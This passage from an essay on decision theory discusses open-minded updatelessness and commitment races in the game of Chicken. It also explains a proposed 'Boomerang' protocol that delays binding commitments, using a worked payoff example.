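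They show that an agent can't always both be impossible to exploit in this way and follow the policy that is best on her revised beliefs. They prefer that she follow the best policy, which seems right if she really accepts those beliefs. Choosing the policy that is best on one's beliefs is the standard that made updatelessness attractive, and refusing to be exploited isn't worth a high risk of crashing.

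In the comments under *open minded updatelessness*, a reader objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. The reply was that the agent gives up no expected value, judged by her new beliefs. That is fair, but the other party responds to her disposition to revise, and he may care little how she judges the result. A predictor who wants her to swerve will look for whatever makes her change her mind.

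Macé and colleagues recognise that an open-minded agent might therefore want to make herself closed-minded. One reason they give is that others may find it easier to simulate an agent who will never revise her policy, so her policy works better as a commitment. If she removes her ability to revise for this reason, she has made a binding commitment because her unbound policy was harder to simulate.

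Open-mindedness also doesn't remove the trade-off between learning and bargaining power. An open-minded agent has a way to correct a prior that omitted something, but two such agents can still start from different priors and crash. Kokotajlo also doubted that open-mindedness helps with what an agent learns by reasoning rather than observation. To correct its policy, an agent has to think about what its prior should have been, and by then it may already have worked out what its rival will do.

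### A delay before commitments bind

The proposed Boomerang protocol is designed for agents that will make binding commitments, and it aims to make the race to commit less dangerous. It needs an institution or a computer network to record when each party publishes a commitment and to enforce those that become binding. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period, during which its maker may withdraw it. In Chicken, this is like having the steering wheel fly back to the driver who threw it out, who then has a last chance to catch it.

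The drivers in its example get −100 each if they crash. If only one goes straight, she gets 10 and the other gets −20. The delay is one minute, and they have three minutes before they meet. The protocol then works as follows:

1. Alice publishes a commitment to go straight after one second. Bob hasn't seen it in time and publishes the same commitment a second later.
2. Before the minute is up, each submits a final decision in scrambled form. Nobody can read it yet, but anyone can check later that its author hasn't changed it.
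3. Because Bob's commitment would become binding after Alice's, he may make his decision depend on hers, while she may not make hers depend on his. He decides to withdraw if she doesn't.
4. They reveal their decisions. Alice has kept her commitment, so Bob's lapses and he swerves.

Nobody may reveal a final decision early. If Alice could immediately prove that she would never withdraw, the drivers would instead race to be the first to prove it. The protocol therefore lets anyone who learns her decision early cancel her commitment.

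Bob could still decide to go straight unconditionally and hope that Alice withdraws. If she withdraws, she gets −20. If she stays and he goes straight with probability b, she averages 10(1 − b) − 100b, or 10 − 110b. So she should stay unless she thinks b is more than about 27%. The protocol makes it more likely that she will stay and he will yield, because both know who was first and only he has the safe option of a conditional decision.

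The delay also gives them time to find an outcome that is better for both. A further rule lets Alice make her decision depend on a later commitment by Bob. He offers to stop his car, declare her the braver driver and pay her 1 if she stops too. She then gets 11 instead of 10, and he gets −1 instead of −20.

This is much better than a crash, but it depends entirely on enforcement. The parties must also be unable, or unwilling, to commit themselves in any other way, since a driver who could throw away her steering wheel would have no use for a delay. According to the proposal, this is its hardest requirement. An agent could also get around the rules by handing her decision to a trusted proxy, who submits it for her and won't change it. The faster party still wins, because the protocol leaves one race at the beginning.

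It uses clock time to decide which policy counts first, and a public record can establish that time. That suits treaties and contracts on a shared network. It doesn't help agents who predict each other's policies without publishing anything, because no record can show when in her reasoning Alice stopped letting Bob's choice affect her own.
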